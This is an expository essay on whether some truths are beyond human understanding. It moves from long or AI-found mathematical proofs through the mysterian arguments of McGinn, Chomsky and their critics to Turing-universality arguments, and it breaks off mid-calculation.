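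The conflict also persists after people have learned the concepts. In timed judgements of scientific statements, students fresh from a lesson and professors with decades of experience were still slower when the science conflicted with early intuitions. This suggests that translation isn't the whole difficulty, since that difficulty should disappear once someone has learned the concepts. The delays were short, so they show only that some conflict remains.

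The argument is therefore right about some unintuitive explanations and wrong about others. General relativity is hard for beginners largely because its concepts take so long to build up, whereas the Monty Hall problem is hard because people already have a wrong answer in mind.

### Proofs that no one can read

In most subjects, a person who finds an explanation unbelievable may turn out to be right. This is rarely a problem with mathematical proofs, because mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct before they ask who understands it. They increasingly do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small core program does the checking. Versions of it exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

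Such a check applies only to the version in code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper about OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. That paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that came with it, so someone who studies the written proof is studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

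By the definition of understanding as an ability, a person who understands a proof can not only follow its steps but also say where it uses each assumption, what would go wrong without that assumption, and whether the same method could prove more.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Suppose some maps needed five, and take one with as few countries as possible. It cannot contain a country with three or fewer neighbours, because we could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour none of its neighbours has. A slightly cleverer argument rules out countries with four neighbours. Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours, so only the case of five is left.

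Alfred Kempe thought he had dealt with that case in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in his argument 11 years later. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced the case with more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and a computer spent over 1,000 hours checking that the map could not contain any of them.

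The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, meaning that she can go through it and see for herself that the conclusion follows. Nobody can do that with the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius named Simon, whose work impresses other mathematicians so much that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that people who rely on a computer also depend on evidence that the computer is trustworthy, as they would in an experiment.

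In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy arose mainly because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. In his view, a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, and proving theorems is only one part of that job. He listed several ways of thinking about the derivative, including as the slope of a curve, a speed at one instant, and the best straight-line approximation near a point, few of which a formal definition alone conveys.

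Later work on the theorem supports Thurston. In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished checking the whole proof with a program similar to Lean. This answered most doubts about the proof's reliability, but people still wanted one that showed why four colours are enough.

An even longer proof concerns triples of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that if every whole number is coloured red or blue, at least one such triple will be all one colour. This can be avoided for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. Their program split the problem into about a trillion cases, ran for two days on 800 processors, and produced a proof that filled 200 terabytes. A person reading it at ten bits per second would need about five million years. Most of the steps are very simple. For example, if 3 and 4 are both red,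 then 5 has to be blue.

Part of the result has a short explanation. Among the numbers up to 7,825, exactly seven triples contain 7,825, one of which is 625, 7,800 and 7,825. Each triple joins 7,825 to a pair of smaller numbers. In every successful colouring up to 7,824, at least one of these pairs must be all red and another all blue, which leaves no colour for 7,825. But the only known explanation of why this must happen is the 200-terabyte proof. There may be no short reason, or nobody may have found it yet. In principle, a computer could settle the question by trying every shorter proof, but there are far too many.

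The longest traditional proof, written by people, classifies the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry in roughly the way that primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians contributed hundreds of articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. The task needed time and helpers, as one would expect with a quantity limit. But a group can believe that its members understand every part of a proof when nobody understands one of the parts. When specialists announced in the early 1980s that this proof was complete, it still had a serious gap. In 2004, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the more than 1,000 further pages needed to close it.

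### From 17 million lines to 76,000

A proof may also be much longer than it needs to be. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of Lean code and no written proof. The Lean community certified it the next day.

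Almost nobody could say why the theorem was true. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself did not yet understand all the arguments. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

The proof looked like an extreme case of the quantity limit, because at ten seconds a line its code would take five and a half years to read without sleep. But Alpöge suspected that most of the code was unnecessary, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof by 99.6%, the Czech site Root.cz reported in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The remaining 76,000 lines would take about nine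 days to read at the same speed. The team also produced a version that is easier to read but longer, at about 300,000 lines.

Understanding is coming more slowly. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements are in tension, much as a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 cannot be less than 1,000. Rubinstein has also written a fuller account with help from several AI models. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), it is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

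A long proof can have a short explanation for the right reader. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. Such a summary helps only people who already know a great deal of number theory, and explaining the argument to anyone else would take several textbooks.

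Superinteressante also suggests why AI-written proofs are so hard to follow. A mathematician who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and some of this knowledge gets into the published text. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao calls it a "penumbra". Readers of 17 million lines of code had almost none of this knowledge.

### A formula that looked like a miracle

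One of the best-known results that AI found in 2026 is a three-line disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. A polynomial map sends each point to a point whose coordinates come from adding and multiplying the old ones. The conjecture is roughly that if such a map always sends neighbouring points to different places, it sends all points to different places.

In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. If we write u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

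```
u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. One can check that the map keeps neighbouring points apart by calculating its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space around each point. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart.

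Anyone who knows some calculus can check all this quickly. But Tao wrote on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that the formula looks like "a massive miracle". The formula contains terms of degree seven, such as x³y³z. For a typical map of that degree, the determinant is a polynomial with 1,330 coefficients, and all but one would have to be zero, yet the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust.

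Tao then worked through a geometric explanation that removes most of the surprise. It starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. So a map that multiplies the two factors sends three different pairs to the same cubic. Neighbouring pairs still have different products. Suppose the linear factor is zero at 1 and the quadratic at 2 and 3. If both factors change slightly, their product is zero at points close to 1, 2 and 3, and the point close to 1 comes from the linear factor.

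One ambiguity remains, since doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic one leaves their product unchanged. Tao removes it by fixing the value of an expression that is zero only when the factors share a root. The remaining pairs form a four-dimensional space, and a condition on the coefficients of the cubic reduces this to three dimensions. To get a counterexample, one has to show that this set of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, meaning that polynomials can convert its points into triples of numbers and back.

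There are essentially three kinds of condition to choose from, and only one works. Tao can explain why the map sends three points to one place and why it keeps neighbours apart, but he confirmed the choice of condition by calculation and wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

Some questions about the formula are still only partly answered. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which products of x, y and z appear in the formula, but could not explain the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction produces those numbers once one chooses suitable coordinates. Rereading the three lines more slowly would not have led anyone to that construction, so by the practical test, the formula was hard to understand because people lacked the right concepts.

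Expectations may also stop people from looking for an explanation. Quanta Magazine describes another mathematical object whose existence Alpöge proved. An influential 1996 paper had stated that no such object could exist, which may be partly why mathematicians had struggled to find it. The paper may have delayed the discovery, but that does not show that people will find the proof hard to believe. Mohammed Abouzaid says in the same article that the effort to digest it has "just begun".

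### A new code and an old lecture hall

The AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to classify because it is both hard to read and new. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations such as x − y = 3 in clock arithmetic, where the numbers start again from 0 after reaching a certain size. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find one by guessing the value of one variable, using the equations to work out the rest, and trying another guess if they conflict. But the conjecture says that if a few equations have to fail, then even when some choice satisfies 99% of them, finding one that satisfies just 1% is *NP-hard*. This means that a fast method for doing it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

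Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. When OpenAI released a proof in October 2026, she said it used a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. She also found the text hard for human mathematicians to read. She spent the next few weeks studying it almost full time with an AI model and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture (Aaronson, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, 2026).

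By early November Moshkovitz could lecture on her "mental map" of the proof. Its main new idea is a code, a way of writing out information so that a few spot checks will reveal errors. Earlier attempts had used two older codes, and she could explain exactly where each had failed and how the new one avoids the problem. The lecture lasted three hours without reaching the argument that the spot checks catch enough errors. Aaronson thinks she probably understands the proof as well as anyone.

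Moshkovitz already knew almost all the background to the new idea, but she still needed weeks to learn it. Someone outside the field would first need years of study, as the argument about how much work translation takes predicts. Aaronson's account doesn't suggest that she found the proof hard to believe.

Specialists have also changed proofs that AI found, which is better evidence of understanding than repeating them. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps, which refutes that assumption,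 although for a million numbers it saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring any extra work it involves. Vassilevska Williams wrote that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened the model's proof. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians also substantially improved, within weeks, on an AI-found answer to another of Erdős's questions, about points exactly one unit apart.

The shortest of these papers, and one of the most recent, is a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, signed by Claude and posted by Anthropic on December 2, 2026. A rotation of ordinary space about an axis moves most points but carries the axis onto itself. The problem is whether every operation of a certain general kind, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must also carry some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs one that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence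 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks.

Length is clearly not the difficulty with this proof, and its conclusion may not be very surprising either. In the 1980s, Per Enflo published a counterexample for a broader class of spaces, in a paper of about 100 pages, so specialists already knew that such operations could exist, though they had not found one in the spaces they cared about most. The confirmation shows that people can follow the new argument, but not whether they can yet adapt the construction, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams adapted theirs.

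Mathematicians often accept proofs that they do not understand. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about polynomials which implies that quantum computers have no great advantage on a certain kind of problem. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an internal Claude model. Aaronson wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it, because it had passed the check in Lean and other experts had understood it. Tymoczko might have called the first reason "Lean says", but mathematicians have always relied on one another in the second way.

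Tao thinks such reliance will become more common unless mathematicians change what they reward. In his 2026 lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, he argued for less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises his view that AI is already good at producing proofs and is quickly getting better at checking them, but that explaining them and fitting them into the rest of mathematics still takes sustained human effort.

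The October release shows how much effort that could be. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), on the blog thezvi, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The model used an average of about three hours' worth of computing on each solution. If one specialist needed a month to digest each group, the whole release would take 31 years. Many specialists can share the work, and some of the results are probably much easier than the Unique Games Conjecture. But even if every proof has someone who can understand it, no one person could take in all of them.

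## The argument that some truths are closed to human minds

Some thinkers argue that humans could never reach certain truths, however much time and help we had. The best known are the philosophers Colin McGinn and Jerry Fodor, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The philosopher Owen Flanagan coined the name "new mysterians" for people who hold such views, although the mysteries they have in mind involve nothing supernatural.

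Their argument has three premises:

- The human mind is an evolved organ with a fixed structure.
- Every organ of this kind has things it cannot represent. A dog's mind, for example, cannot represent prime numbers.
- A gap of this kind is the best explanation of our failure to solve certain old puzzles, above all how the brain produces consciousness.

Someone could accept that there are things human minds can't understand and still doubt that consciousness is one of them, so the argument's general conclusion is much easier to defend than its conclusion about consciousness.

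### Four versions of the argument

*Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) defines a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure varies between types of mind, since monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and we can grasp things that monkeys cannot. A property that a mind cannot grasp is still real, just as ultraviolet light is real though we cannot see it. McGinn leaves open whether some other kind of mind could solve the problem of consciousness.

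Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds can solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he writes that anyone who accepts modern biology should call mysterianism, the view that some truths are closed to us, "truism". The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects that our genes likewise enable some mental abilities and rule out others. Rats cannot learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, however long they train. A differently built intelligence might find our mysteries easy and wonder why we cannot solve them.

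According to Boudry and colleagues, Fodor argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as "just incoherent". His version of the argument does not depend on evolution, so it would apply equally to a mind designed by an engineer.

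Pinker's reason is that natural selection tends to produce only rough solutions to problems in an animal's immediate surroundings. Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe in order to have children, so we should not expect humans to have evolved the brainpower to understand it.

Pinker's version of the argument gives a reason not to expect our minds to be unlimited, but it doesn't show that we have any particular limit. Fodor's and Chomsky's versions make some limit seem unavoidable without showing where it is. McGinn argues in the most detail that one particular problem is beyond us.

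### McGinn's case about consciousness

McGinn assumes that the brain has some natural property, which he calls P, that explains how it produces consciousness. He then considers how people might discover P. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Looking at a brain shows us things arranged in space, and he thinks nothing of that kind could explain why there is any experience at all.

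Scientists also infer the existence of things they cannot observe, but McGinn thinks they could not arrive at P this way. He thinks we form concepts of unobserved things by extending what we do observe, as when we picture a molecule as a very small object. Extending what we see in a brain would only give us concepts of more things in space. He adds that physical observations need only physical explanations, so nothing a scientist saw in a brain would require her to introduce P.

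McGinn has another argument, this one about bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. A general theory of consciousness would have to explain their experiences too. He thinks nobody could understand that part of the theory without knowing what it is like to be a bat, which humans cannot know. So we could not have the general theory, even if we managed to explain human consciousness.

McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, extends the idea to free will, meaning, the self and knowledge. He conjectures that we might be closed to them because we understand things only by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. He calls this CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". Physics explains objects by their particles in this way, and grammar explains sentences by their words. McGinn thinks consciousness is not built out of parts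 of the brain the way a sentence is built out of words, so this method fails to explain it.

He illustrates the idea with imaginary intelligent beings who cannot conceive of gaps inside objects. They can see that objects are compressible, but they cannot explain why, because compression involves particles moving closer together. Compression would seem to them a deep philosophical mystery, though it is elementary physics to us.

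On this view, closure differs from the quantity limit. McGinn writes that a large increase in general intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. Closure also differs from the intuition limit, because nobody can state the correct explanation. McGinn's scientists would be like neuroscientists studying a microprocessor without the idea of an instruction, except that they could never acquire the idea.

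The argument's weakest step is the claim about how people form concepts. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, objects that physicists did not form concepts such as energy and spin by imagining smaller versions of visible things. CALM has a similar difficulty. McGinn grants that quantum physics is hard to understand partly because it does not fit the CALM pattern, but physicists discovered it anyway. So even if CALM correctly describes what people find easy to understand, it may not limit what they can discover.

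### Must a mind with a fixed structure have gaps?

One objection to Chomsky and Fodor is that people can think an endless number of new thoughts. Chomsky replies that an infinite range can still leave things out, just as the infinitely many English sentences include no Greek ones. He is right that being able to think endless new thoughts doesn't guarantee access to every truth, but this doesn't show that any truth is out of reach.

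The comparison with bodies has a similar weakness. Our genes prevent us from growing wings, but we fly in aircraft. Chomsky himself notes that ants and bees navigate in ways we cannot, and that we can sometimes match them with instruments. A limit on the unaided brain matters much less if writing, mathematics or other people can compensate for it. Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of such aids would help.

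Evolutionary arguments do not clearly support pessimism either. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that intelligent creatures could evolve only in a world they could understand, since otherwise intelligence would have been useless to them. This is a good reason to expect people to understand food and weather, but not electrons, which our ancestors could safely ignore. The usual explanation for our understanding of electrons is that science is a by-product of a reasoning ability that evolved for other purposes.

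McGinn replies that a by-product still depends on the ability it came from. If an animal had evolved to reason about underground tunnels, we would not expect it to understand the lives of birds. He can see how physics might have developed from our everyday awareness of objects in space, but he sees no similar route to an explanation of consciousness.

McGinn also relies on the idea that the mind consists of specialised parts, or modules, one of which gives us everyday concepts such as belief and pain that we use easily but cannot explain. Pérez points out that, on McGinn's own account, we also have modules for everyday physics and for language, yet physicists and linguists developed concepts that go far beyond what those modules provide. The existence of modules therefore does not explain why scientists who study the mind cannot do the same, and McGinn needs another reason.

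### Dogs, chimps and the ability to ask

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A dog can neither understand prime numbers nor ask about them, he argued, but people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. He also imagined a library of every possible book, which must include the best account of consciousness in fewer than 500 pages of short, grammatical English sentences. He asked why we couldn't understand the whole book if we could understand each sentence. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further and argued that understanding a question necessarily involves understanding its possible answers.

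The best short account in Dennett's library may still be a bad one. For example, if there is no simpler reason for the result about red and blue triples of numbers than its 200-terabyte proof, even the library's best short explanation of it will leave out almost everything. Kriegel's claim is plausible for yes-or-no questions, but less so for how or why questions. McGinn suggests that children often see a problem before they are able to state its solution.

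*On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) defends the comparison with animals differently, by separating closure that depends on language from closure that does not. Demircioglu concedes that people can understand questions about any property, at least in the weak sense that someone who asks "What do physicists call 'space-time'?" has asked about space-time. But he notes that Dennett accepted that chimps can grasp things that dogs cannot. Neither animal can put a question into words, so language cannot explain the difference. If minds can have gaps unrelated to language, having language does not guarantee that human minds have none.

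Demircioglu claims only that the comparison with animals makes human closure plausible. He likens it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth in some ways, such as being lit by the sun. The resemblance was a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it did not show which planets had life. Similarly, the limits of animals make it reasonable to suspect that we have limits too, but they do not show that consciousness is beyond us.

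### Failing to grasp a theory and failing to find one

Philosophers have long tried and failed to explain consciousness, which is one reason to think that it in particular is closed to us. McGinn says they reduce consciousness to something ordinary, accept it as a fact with no explanation, appeal to a miracle, or deny that it exists, and go in circles because each answer is so unsatisfying that they turn to another. If consciousness is closed to us, they could admit failure without concluding that it is miraculous or unreal.

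McGinn himself calls this history "suggestive but scarcely conclusive". Other possible explanations are that the relevant science is too young or that the question rests on a false assumption. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that asking how matter gives rise to mind could be like asking how an eternal soul enters a body. Even a perfect mind could not answer that second question if such souls do not exist.

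Their main objection is that McGinn slides from "we cannot grasp it" to "we cannot find it". He sets out to show that people lack representational access to the explanation of consciousness, meaning that they can never produce the true theory. But much of his evidence concerns imaginative understanding, or an intuitive grasp. He writes that the head "spins" and that the link between brain and mind seems "eerie". Vlerick and Boudry distinguish four predicaments that people could be in:

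| Predicament | Possible example |
|---|---|
| They can find the true theory and grasp it | The pressure of a gas |
| They cannot find the true theory, and could not grasp it if someone gave it to them | Consciousness, as Vlerick and Boudry read McGinn |
| They cannot find the true theory, but they grasp a false one | Philosophers who think they have explained consciousness, in McGinn's opinion |
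| They can find the true theory but cannot grasp it | Quantum mechanics |

Because of cases like quantum mechanics, bafflement is weak evidence of closure.

This criticism is mostly fair. McGinn asks readers to imagine something they could observe in a brain that would remove the mystery, and treats their failure as evidence that P is unobservable. But his claim about how people form concepts does concern what they can discover, even if it is doubtful for other reasons.

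He also gave some thought to the possibility of having a theory without grasping it. In 1989, he discussed the suggestion that we might already have the right explanation and find it mysterious only because we know our minds by introspection and our brains by perception. He replied that if God gave us P, we would stop being puzzled. He offered little support for this, and the experience of quantum physicists suggests he may have been too confident.

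The idea of such a gift suggests a case missing from the table, in which people could understand a theory if someone gave it to them but could never find it themselves. McGinn considered the gift impossible, but milder cases are familiar. Mathematicians failed for decades to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but after an AI model helped to find one, Tao could explain most of it. Mathematicians might eventually have found it on their own, so it was not closed to them, but the case shows that finding an explanation can be much harder than following it.

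### Observers from space

Boudry and colleagues imagine that alien anthropologists visited the earth 40,000 years ago and reported on what its people could ever understand. The pessimists among them point out that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects, slow speeds and weak gravity. No human has travelled close to the speed of light or been near a truly massive object. The pessimists conclude that, as long as human biology stays the same, people will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics.

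They would have been wrong, although human biology has changed little since then. McGinn uses an example from roughly the same period to argue the opposite. He calls it dogmatic to claim that humans can know everything at their present stage of evolution, and asks readers to consider the same claim about Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. But Cro-Magnons had much the same brains as we do. A Cro-Magnon child raised today could presumably study physics, so adults of that time mainly lacked other people's discoveries.

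The thought experiment shows that we cannot infer from the conditions in which a mind evolved that it can never understand a particular subject, but it does not show that human minds have no limits. The aliens could have made the same prediction about chimpanzees, who still have no physics. We also know about the predicted limits that people overcame, but we might never notice a truth that really was closed to us.

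Boudry and colleagues also object that mysterians claim too much knowledge. To say that we will never explain consciousness, McGinn has to know something about consciousness and human minds, and why those minds cannot explain it. Dennett added that framing a supposedly unanswerable question sets in motion "the very process that might well prove you wrong", because it gives people something to investigate.

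This objection is strong against McGinn's confidence, but it doesn't make limits impossible to discover. Mathematicians proved that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, and they didn't have to work out the complexity of the strings a program would get wrong. They could do this because they had an exact definition of a program. Nobody has a comparably exact account of what a human mind can do, especially one with access to future tools. Chomsky (2020) recommends pushing against our limits while trying to discover them by experiment, which at least doesn't require knowing in advance where they are.

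### Hard and soft limits

The idea that some truths are closed to human minds suggests that people can make progress up to a certain point, beyond which no amount of effort helps. Boudry and colleagues call this a *hard* limit and think a *soft* one is more likely. They compare a soft limit to a swamp, in which each step takes more effort than the last but no step is impossible. Max Planck similarly wrote that every advance in science makes the next task more difficult.

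Suppose that each discovery in some field takes twice as much work as the one before, and that the first takes one person a year. Ten discoveries take 1,023 years of work, which 1,000 people could finish in about a year. Twenty take more than a million years of work, so the same 1,000 people would need about 1,000 more years for the second ten. No discovery in this field is impossible. A tool that halved the work would let people make one more discovery for the same effort, but it would not help them reach a truth that was closed to human minds.

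A soft limit could still leave many truths unknown forever, since people have limited time and money. Vlerick and Boudry do not count this as cognitive closure, which requires that the human mind could not reach the truth even in principle. If consciousness is closed to human minds in this sense, research into how the brain produces it is futile, but if the limit is soft, better methods are worth looking for. Slow progress alone cannot show which is true, because it is expected under a soft limit but also possible under cognitive closure.

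Intuitive grasp may have soft limits too. Boudry and colleagues allow that some future theories might be so difficult that only a few people, and eventually nobody, could get a feel for them. They also think people might get better at making sense of strange theories.

### What a defender can still hold

These objections do not refute the general claim that some truths are closed to us. Vlerick and Boudry say they have refuted McGinn's argument but have not shown that nothing is closed to human minds. Boudry and colleagues say it would be hubris to assume that humans can understand every part of reality.

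McGinn has since put more weight on biology. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he treats closure as a natural law that every organism is built to know some things and not others. He includes everyday limits, such as those on memory and attention. His explanation is now close to Pinker's, that knowing everything would demand too much of an animal and benefit it too little. He also doubts that being good at some kinds of knowledge must make a mind bad at others, an idea Chomsky relies on and McGinn himself used in 1993.

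In the same essay, McGinn writes that we are closed "de facto not de jure". This is compatible with Vlerick and Boudry's description of closure as a *de jure* claim, about what people could know in principle, because McGinn is contrasting biology with logic. He means that a mind that knew everything is logically possible but too demanding to evolve. He can still say that humans, with the minds they evolved, will never explain consciousness.

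However, a limit set by the effort that understanding requires might shift if something else did the work. In 1993, McGinn already allowed that "intellectual prostheses" or an enhanced brain might bring philosophical answers within reach. This concedes a good deal to Boudry and colleagues, whose argument rests on such aids.

McGinn has most recently emphasised that a problem can be hard for us without being complicated. Kuhn summarises his argument in *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, and McGinn checked the summary in June 2026. Consciousness seems to have evolved early and to need only a simple brain, while language evolved late and needs a complex one. Yet people find the basic workings of language much easier to explain. McGinn concludes that consciousness may be a fairly simple natural fact that falls in a human blind spot. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that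 whatever confuses us is complex, but it doesn't show that the blind spot is permanent.

A defender could also retreat to the claim that scientists might one day have an accurate theory of consciousness and still find consciousness as mysterious as ever. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn lists among the principles of his view that understanding a theory differs from understanding what it is about. This version is much easier to believe than the original claim, but Boudry and colleagues consider it much less interesting, since physicists are already used to such theories.

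McGinn's 1993 book contains another modest position, which he calls a *bias* thesis, that a mind may be badly suited to a question without being closed to it. He compares such a mind to a person born with damage to the part of the brain that learns language, who has to work out grammar by conscious reasoning. She would progress slowly and might think language was a very deep subject, while children around her learned to speak without lessons.

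## The argument that any reasoner can understand anything, given time

The science fiction writer Greg Egan thinks people could eventually understand anything that any other being can. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he compares minds to computers. With the right program, his 1988 Amiga home computer could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects something similar is true of every being that has mastered abstract reasoning. Aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation would know much that we don't, but he believes we could understand all of it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

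*Universality* is the claim that any mind past a certain threshold can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough time and storage. If it is true, nothing that another mind could understand is cognitively closed to us. An unintuitive explanation would only take longer to learn, so the only real limit would be the quantity of information.

Taken literally, the comparison with computers needs four premises:

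- A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and storage.
- A person with a notebook is a universal computer.
- When a mind understands something, it does so by carrying out a computation.
- Anyone who carries out the same computation understands the same thing.

### Turing's universal machine

The idea of a universal computer comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that works on a strip of paper divided into squares. The strip is as long as the machine needs. The machine looks at one square at a time and follows a table of rules. This table adds one to a binary number, starting from its last digit:

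| Symbol in the square | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 0 and moves one square to the left |
| 0 or blank | Writes 1 and stops |

Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the 0 before them to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve). More complicated machines have several tables, called states, and each rule also specifies which table to use next.

A table of rules is text, so someone can write it on the strip. Turing showed that a single machine can read any other machine's rules and input from the strip and work out, step by step, what that machine would do. Such a machine is called *universal*. Apart from their limited memory, modern computers are universal, which is why one laptop can both play chess and edit photographs. A faster computer saves time, but it cannot compute anything that a slow universal machine with enough storage could not. This is true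 even of quantum computers, which an ordinary computer can simulate, though very slowly.

Machines that cannot write anything down are weaker. Suppose a machine with ten states has to check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. A row can start with any number of opening brackets, and at least two of the eleven numbers from 0 to 10 must leave the machine in the same state. If the closing brackets that follow match one of those two numbers, the machine gives the same answer for both rows, so it gets one wrong. A machine with a strip to write on can check rows of any length.

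Scott Aaronson used this difference in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) to argue that future AI would not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Every machine past a certain threshold can simulate every other, so no computer is as far beyond Turing's machines as those are beyond machines that cannot write. Aaronson granted that a being that thought 10,000 times as fast as we do would be impressive, but he thought we could still follow its history "in extreme slow motion". A person would need 10,000 years to go through one year of its thinking.

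In the same post, Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away, which now looks far too long. His argument about the ceiling does not depend on that guess. "Slow motion" fairly describes the 31 years one specialist might need to digest the proofs OpenAI released in October.

### A person with a notebook

People can follow a table of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote instructions during the Second World War for clerks who did calculations by hand to help break German codes. So a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, if she lives long enough and corrects her mistakes. Without paper, she has only her limited memory and is more like the machine that could not count brackets.

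But even very simple systems can be universal in Turing's sense. Rule 110, which works on a row of black and white cells in the same way as rule 30, is universal, and nobody thinks the cells understand physics. One reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by Egan's argument they should be able to understand us. Egan could reply that an earthworm cannot follow written rules, but that reply would not work for rule 110. If people can understand everything, they must have something more than Turing universality.

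### Calculating one word fragment by hand

A large language model writes its answers one word fragment at a time. In a *dense* network, every weight plays a part in producing each fragment. Each weight needs about one multiplication and one addition, so a network with a trillion weights takes about two trillion steps. At one step per second, a person would need

2 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 63,000 years

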